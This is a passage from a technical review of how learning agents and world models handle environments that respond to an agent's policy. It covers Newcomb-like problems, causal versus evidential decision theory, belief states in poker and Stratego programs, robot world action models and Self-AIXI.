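| Time spent choosing | Left out; the controller is very fast | Left out; the actor needs no search | Left out; matters if the world moves during the search | Left out; the first version waits for the user |
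| Chosen or executed action | Whichever the data record | Whichever the data record | The same in board games | In the first version, codes inferred from visible changes |
| Death or defeat in the game | Predicted in Doom | In DreamerV3's continuation signal | In the rewards and values | Only as far as the frames show it |
| Damage to the computer | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| The model's own effect on the world | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

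## What goes wrong when the world responds to the agent's policy?

When the world responds to an agent's policy as well as to its actions, a planner that uses an action-conditioned model can gradually converge on a bad policy or never converge at all. The model has no input for the policy, so its prediction for each action includes the effects of the current policy, which change as soon as the planner changes the policy.

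### Newcomb's problem for a learner

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone. Yet most agents that two-box leave with $1,000, and most that one-box leave with $1,000,000.

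Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), turn this into a problem that an agent faces again and again. In their version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how any particular random choice will come out. It fills the opaque box with probability p, the agent's own rate of one-boxing. With Nozick's sums, the average rewards are

one-boxing: p × 1,000,000

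two-boxing: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Suppose the agent starts by picking at random, so p is 0.5. It learns that one-boxing earns 500,000 on average and two-boxing earns 501,000, so it shifts towards two-boxing. By the time p has fallen to 0.01, one-boxing earns 10,000 and two-boxing earns 11,000, so two-boxing is still ahead by 1,000. The agent ends up taking both boxes every time and earning 1,000.

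A policy's average reward is

p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

so lowering p from 0.50 to 0.49 costs the agent 9,990 per round. The learner can't see this loss in its comparison of the two actions, because the loss hits both of them equally. Each of its estimates was correct for the policy it was following at the time.

Bell and colleagues study agents that learn the value of each action without a world model, and they leave model-based agents to future work. The difference hardly matters in a one-step problem like this one. A world model trained on the agent's recent rounds would predict the same two averages, and a planner using it would pick two-boxing for the same reason.

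### What such a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues describe the possible end points with a concept from philosophy. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes is a best action, given that the agent follows that policy. In symbols, write q(a | π) for the expected reward of action a while the agent follows π. Then π is strongly ratifiable if

π(a) > 0 only for actions a with the highest q(a | π)

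Always one-boxing fails this test, because an agent with that policy would earn 1,001,000 by taking both boxes once. Always two-boxing passes, because the opaque box is then empty and one-boxing would earn nothing.

Their main theorem covers agents that meet two conditions. In the long run, the agent almost always picks the action it rates highest, and if its policy settles down, its estimates become accurate for that policy. If such an agent converges to a policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the agent keeps visiting. Standard learning rules such as Q-learning meet the second condition if the agent never stops exploring and the rewards vary continuously with the policy. A second theorem shows that a strongly ratifiable policy exists in every environment with this kind of continuity. Neither theorem shows that the policy performs well or that the agent will reach it.

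| Problem | Best policy and its average reward | Strongly ratifiable policies and their average rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always one-box: 1,000,000 | Always two-box: 1,000 |
| Matching a copy of oneself, where both choosing A pays 2, both choosing B pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0 | Always A: 2 | Always A: 2; always B: 1; A one time in three: 0.67 |
| Death in Damascus | Pick either city with equal probability: 5 | The same: 5 |
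| Rock-paper-scissors against a copy, where a win pays 1 and a loss costs 10 | Always the same move: 0 | All moves equally often: −3 |

Exploration does harm in Newcomb's problem, although it helped the agent that kept taking a five-dollar bill because it had never tried the ten. Without endless exploration, Bell and colleagues can prove only weak ratifiability, which requires all the actions the policy actually takes to be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this requirement, including always one-boxing. An agent that happens to start with one-boxing and never tries anything else keeps earning 1,000,000 a round, because it never discovers the extra 1,000 from two-boxing.

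### A learner that never settles

In Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, Death will be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and the agent has to choose a city. Death knows the agent's policy and is in each city with the probability that the agent is. Surviving pays 10 and meeting Death pays 0, so

staying in Damascus: 10 × π(Aleppo)

fleeing to Aleppo: 10 × π(Damascus)

The only strongly ratifiable policy is an even mix, which earns 5 on average. Another agent might go to the city it rates higher with probability 0.9 and explore the other with probability 0.1. While it prefers Damascus, Damascus earns 1 on average and Aleppo earns 9, so its estimate for Damascus falls until Aleppo looks better and it switches. The rewards then swap, and before long it switches back. Its average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. The less it explores, the more predictable it is in any given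 round, and its average reward falls towards 0.

This agent can't converge, because its rule never produces an even mix. A softmax agent can mix, since it picks better-rated actions more often without always picking the best. A temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the better-rated actions. Bell and colleagues tested softmax on a lopsided version of the problem, where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 and the best policy is to go there two times in three. The agent reliably learned this policy if they lowered the temperature slowly enough.

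Softmax doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action "Repellor Problem" in which the only ratifiable policy is an equal mix, but a softmax agent near that mix learns to move away from it. They prove that the agent almost surely never converges, and they conjecture the same for the rock-paper-scissors game from the table. In five runs, a mostly greedy agent moved from one favourite move to the next and stayed with each for longer and longer.

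### When the action itself predicts what is in the box

In most tellings of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the very action the agent will take. Suppose it is right 99% of the time. A model fitted to p(reward | action) then learns

one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

A planner with this model takes one box. Bell and colleagues note that an agent that can't randomise unpredictably could treat this version as an ordinary decision process in which rewards depend only on actions. The data have changed, but the planner and the type of model are the same.

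The two outcomes match the advice of two rival theories. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected result when one sets the action by intervention, leaving beliefs about everything it can't influence unchanged. It favours two-boxing, since the predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence when calculating the expected result, and it favours one-boxing. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

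A fitted model can give either theory's answer, depending on the records it was fitted to. If the records come from a single fixed policy that randomises, the action reveals nothing further about the box, and the model gives the causal answer. It also gives the causal answer if the agent chooses by flipping a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee. If the predictor foresees the actual choice, the model gives the evidential answer.

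Mixing records from different policies can also produce the evidential answer. Suppose the predictor again knows only the policy. Half of the records come from an early policy that one-boxed 90% of the time, and half from a later one that did so 10% of the time. Nine in ten of the one-boxing records then come from the early policy, when the box was usually full. The fraction of full boxes among them is

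0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and among the two-boxing records it is 0.18. The model predicts 820,000 for one-boxing and 181,000 for two-boxing, so the planner now takes one box. That preference won't last if the agent keeps exploring. Once most of the records come from the new policy, the occasional two-boxing earns about 1,001,000, and the model learns that two-boxing is better. Dreamer trains on records from many earlier versions of its actor, so in such an environment its behaviour could depend on how much old experience it keeps.

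*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) finds that an agent learning from its own experience can answer "what if" questions with conditional probabilities. Newcomb's problem is a natural exception. There, a predictor fills a box based on its forecast of the agent's choice, so something inside the agent causes both the choice and the contents of the box.

### The two theories over several steps

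Everitt and his co-authors extend both theories to agents that act repeatedly. In their model, a hidden state contains facts about the agent that the agent doesn't know. It influences both what the agent does and what it perceives. The theories differ in how they predict the next percept:

| Version | Prediction of the next percept | What counts as evidence about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential causal | p(percept \| history, do(action)) | The history only |
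| Action-evidential | p(percept \| history, action) | The history and the next action |
| Policy-evidential | p(percept \| history, action, rest of the policy) | The history, the next action and everything the agent would do later |

Causal decision theory has only one sequential version, because intervening on later actions gives no evidence about earlier percepts. Evidential decision theory has two, action-evidential and policy-evidential, and Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor now to test for the parasite and remove it, and may meet a kitten later. The policy-evidential agent notes that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws that conclusion only when it meets a kitten, so it goes to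 the doctor.

In an ordinary rollout, outcomes can't depend on later actions. A planner that uses a model fitted to records therefore follows the action-evidential rule, or the causal rule if the recorded actions carried no evidence. To follow the policy-evidential rule, the planner would need a different kind of model.

Two variants of Newcomb's problem show a drawback of each theory. In the first, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. A causal agent signs if the predictor hasn't made its prediction yet. The fine makes one-boxing the better choice, the predictor foresees this, and the agent leaves with $700,000 instead of $1,000. Evidential agents already know they will one-box and don't need the contract. In the second variant, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. A causal agent doesn't care either way. An evidential agent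 refuses to look, because it would take both boxes once it knew what was inside.

### Games with hidden information

Designers of game-playing programs had to deal with policy-dependent values long before any program met a Newcomb predictor. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain the difficulty with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the expected scores are

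rock: 2s − p

paper: r − 2s

scissors: 2p − 2r

All three are zero when r and p are 0.4 and s is 0.2. If both players use this mix, neither can gain by changing, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

The first player could search for a move as MuZero would, by trying each action and looking up the value of the position that follows. In equilibrium, rock, paper and scissors all lead to positions worth 0, so the search gives no reason to prefer the 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 mix to playing rock every time. But an opponent who knows that the player always picks rock will answer with paper, and rock is then worth −1. The value of rock depends on how often the player chooses it, even though the opponent never sees the move before replying.

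Chess and Go avoid this because both players see the whole position. In poker, an opponent has to infer a player's cards from the bets, and the inference depends on the player's policy. Suppose each player holds one card from a deck of 52. If a player always raises with an ace and raises with other cards one time in ten, then after a raise the chance of an ace is

4 / (4 + 48 × 0.1) ≈ 0.45

If the player raises with every card, the chance is only 4/52, or about 0.08. The action is the same in both cases, but it leaves the opponent with different beliefs and so leads to a different situation.

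The solution is to include those beliefs in the state. Brown and colleagues imagine a referee who alone sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of folding, calling or raising for every card it might hold, and the referee draws the action for the card it really holds. Everyone can then work out the chance that each player holds each card. These probabilities and the public events so far form a public belief state. In the one-card game, this state contains 104 probabilities, and a move consists of 156 numbers, three for each possible card. If the players know each other's policies, this game is strategically identical to the original, but the players have no private information, so a search over its states is sound. The player now chooses part of a policy at each turn instead of a single action.

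Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, learns the value of such states by playing against itself. They prove that it approaches a Nash equilibrium in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. ReBeL played 7,500 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against Dong Kim, a top professional. It won an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand, with a standard deviation of 0.069 (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).

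ReBeL doesn't know its opponent's policy in a real match, so it picks a random step of its solver's calculation and assumes the policies from that step. The policies from any single step may be lopsided, but over many games they average out to roughly the equilibrium mix. Assuming that the opponent follows the solver's final solution would be risky. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, a solver might return probabilities of 0.4001 for rock and 0.3999 for paper. The exact best reply would then be to play paper every time, which loses to scissors.

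Belief states become unwieldy when players hide a lot of information. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible private hands, while the board game Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by training a network on games played by their program's final policy to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. The program, Ataraxos, samples likely arrangements, plays out candidate moves in each, and makes one small update to its policy instead of taking the best-looking move. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Researchers still use belief states where they are practical. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), for example, began as an adaptation of ReBeL to competitive Pokémon.

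A world model can keep the action as a free input even when the world responds to the agent's policy. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) extends MuZero to games with hidden information but no chance events. Its dynamics function takes a latent state and an action for each player. The search accounts for the players' policies, and to do so it has to cover every position consistent with what both players can see, including positions the agent knows are not the real one. In poker, for example, a player with two kings who searched only positions with those kings would be planning as if the opponent knew about them. In large games, the search won up to 80% of its matches against a strong method that plays without look-ahead.

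### Comparing whole policies

A learner can also escape the drift in Newcomb's problem by rating policies instead of actions. If it one-boxes half the time for a while and then 51% of the time, its average reward rises from 500,500 to 510,490, so it keeps increasing how often it one-boxes.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, base an algorithm on comparisons of this kind. Performative reinforcement learning studies environments whose rules shift with the policy an agent deploys. For example, a recommender system's users adapt to its recommendations. Most methods in the field retrain the agent on its current environment until the policy stops changing. This "stable" policy is optimal in the environment it brings about, a condition close to ratifiability. But Chen and Huang note that it can fall short of the best policy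 by a fixed amount, however long the training lasts. Their algorithm estimates how a slight shift in the policy changes the total reward, and provably finds the best policy in polynomial time. The proof holds when the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy, and when this response is weak enough relative to a bonus the agent gets for varying its actions.

A learner may be unable to reach even a stable policy. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) proves that a learner can always become stable against small changes by drawing its policy at random from a set, however abruptly the environment reacts. Stability against arbitrary changes requires further assumptions about how much the environment's transitions can change.

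The most direct recent test on Newcomblike problems uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses can't capture the whole world. Such an agent may hold a set of possible environments without giving them probabilities, and it picks the policy with the best worst-case result. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, wrote a first working version for small problems. In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy, so an agent that one-boxes at rate p earns on average

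10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

| Predictor's accuracy | Always one-boxing | Always two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 1 |

One-boxing is better whenever the accuracy is above 0.55. Across 1,000 simulated episodes per setting, the agent consistently chose the better policy both above and below that threshold. It also found the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the matching game, some of which require randomizing between actions.

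However, the agent had nothing to learn, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy. It used these to compare a list of candidate policies. Any agent that ranked whole policies with the formula above would do the same, so the experiment supports rating whole policies more than it supports worst-case reasoning.

The worst-case rule affected results in a separate test without a predictor, where the option with the higher reward could be a trap that sometimes lost the agent 1,000 in reward. In mostly risky worlds, an ordinary Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure of being safe had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution reduced its reward. It typically earned 39.6 less than the best policy, while the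 Bayesian agent earned 0.4 less.

### Are such environments rare, and can a larger state absorb them?

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills boxes based on the agent's policy. Many robots and game-playing programs face nothing like this. Everitt and colleagues accept that the usual separation of agent and environment is accurate for chess, Go and video games. Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike, since most of what surrounds a self-driving car reacts only to what the car does.

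The part of the world that reacts to the policy can still matter. Bell and colleagues describe a trial in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so the trial is a fair test, and careful driving turns out to be worth the extra time. If a company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of them, and journeys take longer than expected from the trial. Drivers have already taken advantage of cautious self-driving cars in this way.

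The prediction doesn't have to be very accurate either. With Nozick's payoffs in Aryal and colleagues' formula, one-boxing is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues point out that employers judging an applicant's honesty often do much better than chance, and that someone with access to an AI system's source code could do better still.

The second objection, that a larger state can account for the world's dependence on the agent's policy, is sometimes right. Suppose the predictor fills the box according to the share of one-boxing in the agent's last 100 choices, and the model's state includes that record. One-boxing now costs 1,000, but it raises the chance of a full box by 0.01, worth 10,000, in each of the next 100 rounds. An ordinary planner that looks only one round ahead will therefore take one box. An action-conditioned model can handle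 reputation if its state includes the reputation and the planner looks far enough ahead to benefit from it.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes exact reductions of this kind from mere resemblances. Treating other agents as part of the environment is exact while their policies stay fixed but fails while they are learning. Some multi-agent problems reduce exactly to a single-agent problem with a larger state, but computing that state can require knowledge of the environment's rules that a learner doesn't have. ReBeL's belief states are also a larger state, and they work only because ReBeL computes them from the players' policies.

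A record of past actions isn't enough if the world responds to what the agent *would* do. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, built 25 environments that run a simulated copy of the agent. In one, a button appears in a quarter of the rounds. Pushing it earns 1, and leaving it alone costs 1. In the other rounds, the environment checks whether the agent would have pushed a button if there had been one, and takes away 1 if so or pays 1 if not. Always pushing earns

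0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5

per round, and never pushing earns 0.5. Four standard learning algorithms scored between −0.50 and −0.24 after 100,000 steps. An action-conditioned model would make the same mistake with perfectly accurate predictions, since pushing a visible button really does earn 1 and nothing the agent does in a room without a button makes any difference.

Programs are easier to copy or simulate in this way than people are. Two robots with the same software play the matching game whenever they meet in a narrow corridor. Developers also run agents in simulated worlds before release, which is how Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri meant theirs to be used. An agent's chance of release then depends on what its policy does in situations that may never come up afterwards.

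## What is gained and lost by putting the agent inside the model?

A model that contains the agent can represent copies of the agent, predictors that study it, and the agent's own habits. But someone then has to define what it means to suppose that the agent takes an action the model predicts it won't take. How hard this is depends on how much of the agent the model includes.

### The policy as an extra input

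The smallest change keeps the action free and adds the policy as a second free input:

p(next observation | history, action, policy)

A policy-conditioned model of this kind can learn that the same action has different results under different policies. Take Newcomb's problem again, with half of the records from a policy that one-boxed 90% of the time and half from one that did so 10% of the time. A model without the policy input mixes the two. With the rate of one-boxing as an input, it can keep them apart:

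| Rate of one-boxing | Prediction for one-boxing | Prediction for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

A planner can still use these predictions badly. If it holds the rate at 0.9 while comparing actions, it picks two-boxing and starts to move towards the bottom row. If it varies the rate with the action, it finds that one-boxing agents earn far more. The formula that Aryal and colleagues gave their infra-Bayesian agent was a handwritten model of this kind.

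The extra input also helps with confounding. In the bear example, a model with this input could predict 0.85 for a hug from an agent that treats bears correctly 90% of the time, and 0.25 for a hug from an agent that ignores which bear it has met.

It is difficult to describe the policy to the model. Instead of supplying all of a network's weights, an engineer could run the policy on a fixed list of test situations and feed the model the resulting actions. The list has to cover all the behavior that the environment responds to. For example, if the environment's response depends on whether the agent would push a button that isn't there, one of the test situations needs to include that button. Even then, a prediction for a policy unlike any in the training data is as uncertain as one for an action the data doesn't cover.

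### One network used as a policy or as a world model

A sequence model includes more of the agent, because it predicts the actions too. Schubert, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control*, trained a transformer on recordings of simulated robots. They turned every number in a recording into a token, whether it belonged to an observation, a reward or an action, and trained the network to predict each token from the earlier ones. For one time step, the predictions multiply to

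p(reward | past) × p(action | past, reward) × p(next observation | past, reward, action)

where "past" includes the current observation. The product is a joint model, but an engineer can use each factor separately. Sampling from the middle factor gives a policy that imitates the recorded one. Supplying an action by hand and sampling from the last factor gives an action-conditioned world model with the same weights.

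The network generalised better as a world model than as a policy. Schubert and colleagues trained it on expert recordings of up to 10,000 simulated bodies, then tested it on ten new ones. As a world model, combined with a planner that tried random action sequences, the larger network earned about half of the best possible reward. As a policy, it showed no significant generalisation, even though each test began with a recording of expert behaviour. A version trained on a single body reached about 80% of the optimum, so the network was capable of imitation. The policy likely generalised worse because the best way to move varies between bodies, with some walking like a centipede and others rolling, while the same physics applies to all of them.

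Supplying other actions had drawbacks, because the recordings showed expert behaviour but the planner tried random actions. For a pole on a cart and a simple walker, planning with the model still worked as well as planning with the true physics. For a humanoid, planning with the model fell short of expert performance. Schubert and colleagues then used the network's own policy to propose actions, added some noise, and let the planner choose among them. This brought the humanoid close to expert performance. As in MuZero's search, a prediction of the agent's own action helped keep the supplied actions near the training data.

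A planner's random actions may also mislead the network about an unfamiliar body, though these experiments don't isolate this problem. The network has to infer the body from the history, and an expert's actions are evidence about the body the expert controls. Random actions provide no such evidence, but the network could treat them as if they did, much as in self-delusion.

### World action models

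The world action models of 2026 apply joint prediction to video and real robots. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, write one as

p(future frames, actions | current frame, instruction)

and define it as a policy that couples its choice of actions with a prediction of what the robot will observe. The action has moved from the right of the bar to the left. What a user supplies is an instruction, such as "put the dishes in the sink".

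*Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (An, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes cascaded from joint designs. In a typical cascaded model, a video network first predicts video of the robot carrying out the task. A separate network, often an inverse dynamics model, then infers the actions that would produce those frames. The video network can learn from footage without action records, but its errors carry over into the actions. For the corridor robot, such a model might generate a video of the robot driving to the right-hand wall and infer "right, right". If an engineer changes the second action to "left", the video stays the same, because the model generated it before the actions.

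A joint model generates video and actions in one network. It typically starts with random noise in place of both and removes the noise in repeated passes. DreamZero and LingBot-VA work this way while controlling a robot.

The action-only form, used by Fast-WAM and An and colleagues' NAVA-WAM, learns to predict video in training but generates only actions when the robot runs. On a real robot arm, NAVA-WAM completed 93.3% of attempts at tabletop tasks, against 66.7% for DreamZero and 53.3% for π0.5, a policy that maps images and instructions directly to actions. In the last stage of training, An and colleagues stop NAVA-WAM's video part from reading the actions so that the robot can compute visual features once and reuse them. As a result, changing the action no longer changes the predicted video.

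### What makes world action models generalise

Generating video slows a robot down, so it matters whether the robot needs the video. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni et al., 2026) compares two versions of the same network trained on the same data. The action part reads the future frames as the network denoises them in the "explicit" version, but only features of the current frame in the "latent" version.

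On familiar simulated tasks, the two had almost equal success rates, 97.75% and 96.85%. Zhou and colleagues then changed the camera angle, lighting and other conditions, cut the number of demonstrations, and withheld whole groups of tasks from training. They also built Simple-WAM, which replaces the future frames with pure noise and passes it through the video part only once.

| Test | Explicit | Latent | Simple-WAM |
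|---|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| New tasks, with videos but no action records | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| Computing time per batch of actions | 286.9 ms | 62.0 ms | 74.7 ms |

The idea for Simple-WAM came from an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues stopped updating the explicit version's future frames early. After one pass over pure noise, the success rate was already 8.2 to 89.8 percentage points higher than the latent version's, depending on the test. The nine remaining passes added at most 1.8 points. The robot therefore benefits from the features the network computes to predict the future, and hardly at all from a finished picture of it. Those features depend on the network's training. When the researchers replaced the noise with zeros, success on one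 set of new tasks fell from 97.2% to 9.8%.

On a real two-armed robot, Simple-WAM succeeded at a new sorting task in 2.2% of attempts without training on any data from the task, and in 87.8% after training on videos of the task without action records. All of these results come from one video network with five billion parameters and no large-scale robot pretraining, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for other networks.

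Simple-WAM computes its features of the future once, before it selects an action, and never turns them into frames. It is a good policy partly because it skips the step that would show what a different action leads to, which makes it less useful for comparing actions.

### Actions sometimes given and sometimes predicted

A single network can learn to do both. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*, built one called OneWM. Its video part reads the actions up to the frame it is predicting, while its action part reads the observed images and the earlier actions but no future frames. In training, they varied how much of the action sequence the network had to work out for itself:

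- In 15% of examples, OneWM receives the true actions and predicts only the video.
- In 60%, it receives actions mixed with noise and has to restore them as well as predict the video.
- In 25%, the early actions are true and the later ones noisy.

After training, an engineer can give the network a sequence of actions and get a video of the result. If the actions start as pure noise instead, the same network generates them and acts as a policy.

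OneWM's policy improved when its video part learned from true actions. Under changed conditions, OneWM succeeded 59.3% of the time, against 53.4% for a version whose video part had no access to actions and 52.5% for one given only noisy actions. On a harder set of household tasks, it scored 36.7%, against 28.3% for the version without access to actions. Learning to choose actions also made the video slightly more accurate. Under changed conditions, its PSNR was 21.05 decibels, compared with 20.54 for the same architecture trained only to predict video from given actions. Su and colleagues note that Nvidia's Cosmos 3, which lets information flow both ways in time, lost a little video quality when it learned to predict actions as well. The mutual benefit may depend on the design.

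When Su and colleagues raised the share of examples with true actions to 25% and cut the share with fully noisy actions to 30%, the video stayed about as accurate, but the policy's success rate under changed conditions fell from 59.3% to 38.0%.

OneWM can also run on its own predictions. It chooses 32 actions, predicts eight frames, uses the last frame as its current observation and repeats the process. Su and colleagues ran 16 rounds, or 25.6 seconds of imagined time, without new observations. An engineer can interrupt the loop and substitute another action.

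| Design | What it generates when the robot runs | Can it predict the result of another action? |
|---|---|---|
| Cascaded | Video or video features, then actions | Only with an additional model that takes the action as input |
| Joint | Video and actions together | Yes, if the video part reads the actions and an engineer can fix them, but each answer requires generating video |
| Action-only | Actions | Not in normal use, and in NAVA-WAM the video part no longer reads them |
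| OneWM | Actions, or video for given actions | Yes, at the cost of generating video and of balancing two kinds of training |

Even a "yes" in the last column is weak evidence of accuracy. Su and colleagues scored the video against recordings of the same actions, which does not test accuracy on unusual or failing actions. Joint models are also as vulnerable to confounding as other world models.

### Self-AIXI

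With OneWM, an engineer decides when to predict an action and when to supply one. An agent that plans with a model of itself needs its own rule for this. AIXI avoids the problem by assuming that it will make the best choice at every later step. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced this assumption with a prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, which they introduced in 2023, has a weighted set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It updates the second set by watching which actions it takes. For each possible action, it computes

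Q(history, action) = expected reward from taking this action now and then behaving as predicted

and it takes the action with the highest Q. Only the present action is a free input, while all later ones are predictions. Each choice is at least as good, by the agent's own estimate, as the behaviour it predicted. These choices enter its history, so it comes to predict better behaviour from itself, which changes its estimates for the next choice.

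Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the values of Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's hypotheses about its own policy include the one it follows. The second, which they call being "sensible off-policy", is roughly that the agent's shortfall does not become much larger after actions it avoids.

An example shows why the second assumption is needed. Opening a door costs 1 and lets the agent collect 10 on the other side. Self-AIXI would certainly collect the 10 once it got there, but it predicts that it would do so only 5% of the time. It therefore values opening the door at

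0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5

and keeps it shut, so it never observes the behaviour that would correct its prediction. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, dispense with the assumption by analysing a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random. That version would eventually open the door, and they prove that it comes close to optimal in the long run.

The other assumption involves a circular dependency. Adding Self-AIXI's policy to its list of hypotheses changes its predictions, which in turn changes the policy. Catt and colleagues left the choice of a suitable list to future work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) and Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program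 could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random in borderline cases.

Self-AIXI can represent its habits, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. It therefore learns nothing from its own choice about what a copy of itself will do. For this reason, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* describes one version of the agent as a kind of one-step causal decision theorist.

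### Agents that predict a whole universe

In embedded universal predictive intelligence, Meulemans and colleagues merge the two sets of beliefs. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent treats its own actions as evidence about which universe it is in. After each action, it multiplies the weight of each universe by the probability that universe gave to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

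To turn these predictions into a choice, the agent sets aside the predicted probabilities of its own actions and puts a policy π in their place. It keeps the predicted percepts:

π(action | history) × ρ(percept | history, action)

Here ρ is the weighted average of all the universes. The agent picks the π with the highest expected reward. This is the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues, applied to a model that contains the agent.

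The prisoner's dilemma shows what the agent gains. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent gives a weight of 0.8 to universes in which the other player is a copy that always makes the same move, and 0.2 to universes in which the other player flips a coin. In both kinds, the agent itself is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so its move doesn't change the weights. The chance that the two moves match is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the expected payoffs are

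cooperate: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

The agent cooperates. An agent that treats its move as an intervention would expect the other player to cooperate half the time regardless of that move, so it would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, and would defect.

Conditioning on one's own action also causes self-delusion in a model that imitates a better-informed expert. With a true copy of the agent, however, one program produces both moves, so the correlation persists when the agent chooses for itself. The formula is the same in both cases, and whether it leads to good decisions depends on whether the agent's hypotheses describe how it actually chooses.

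Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge to the truth if it gives the true universe positive weight. When several such agents interact, they approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its moves are related to the others'. An equilibrium based on the real relationships requires further conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that copies will cooperate. They also prove that a prior favouring simple universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its surroundings, since a universe with similar agents has a shorter description.

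### Supposing an action that will not happen

The formula for choosing an action requires ρ(percept | history, action) for every action, including those the agent is sure it will not take. As in any joint model, this quantity is undefined if the action has probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives every history a probability above zero. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

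This makes the quantity defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent is choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. It gives a weight of 0.99 to a universe in which it always takes the five and each bill pays its face value. The remaining 0.01 goes to a universe in which it picks a bill at random and receives $0, $1, $5 or $10 with equal probability, whichever bill it picks. If the agent supposes that it takes the ten, only the random universe remains possible, and the expected payoff is

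(0 + 1 + 5 + 10) / 4 = 4

Taking the five has an expected payoff of about 4.995, so the agent takes it. This mistake resembles the one in the five-and-ten problem, but it comes from an unlucky prior rather than a self-referential proof.

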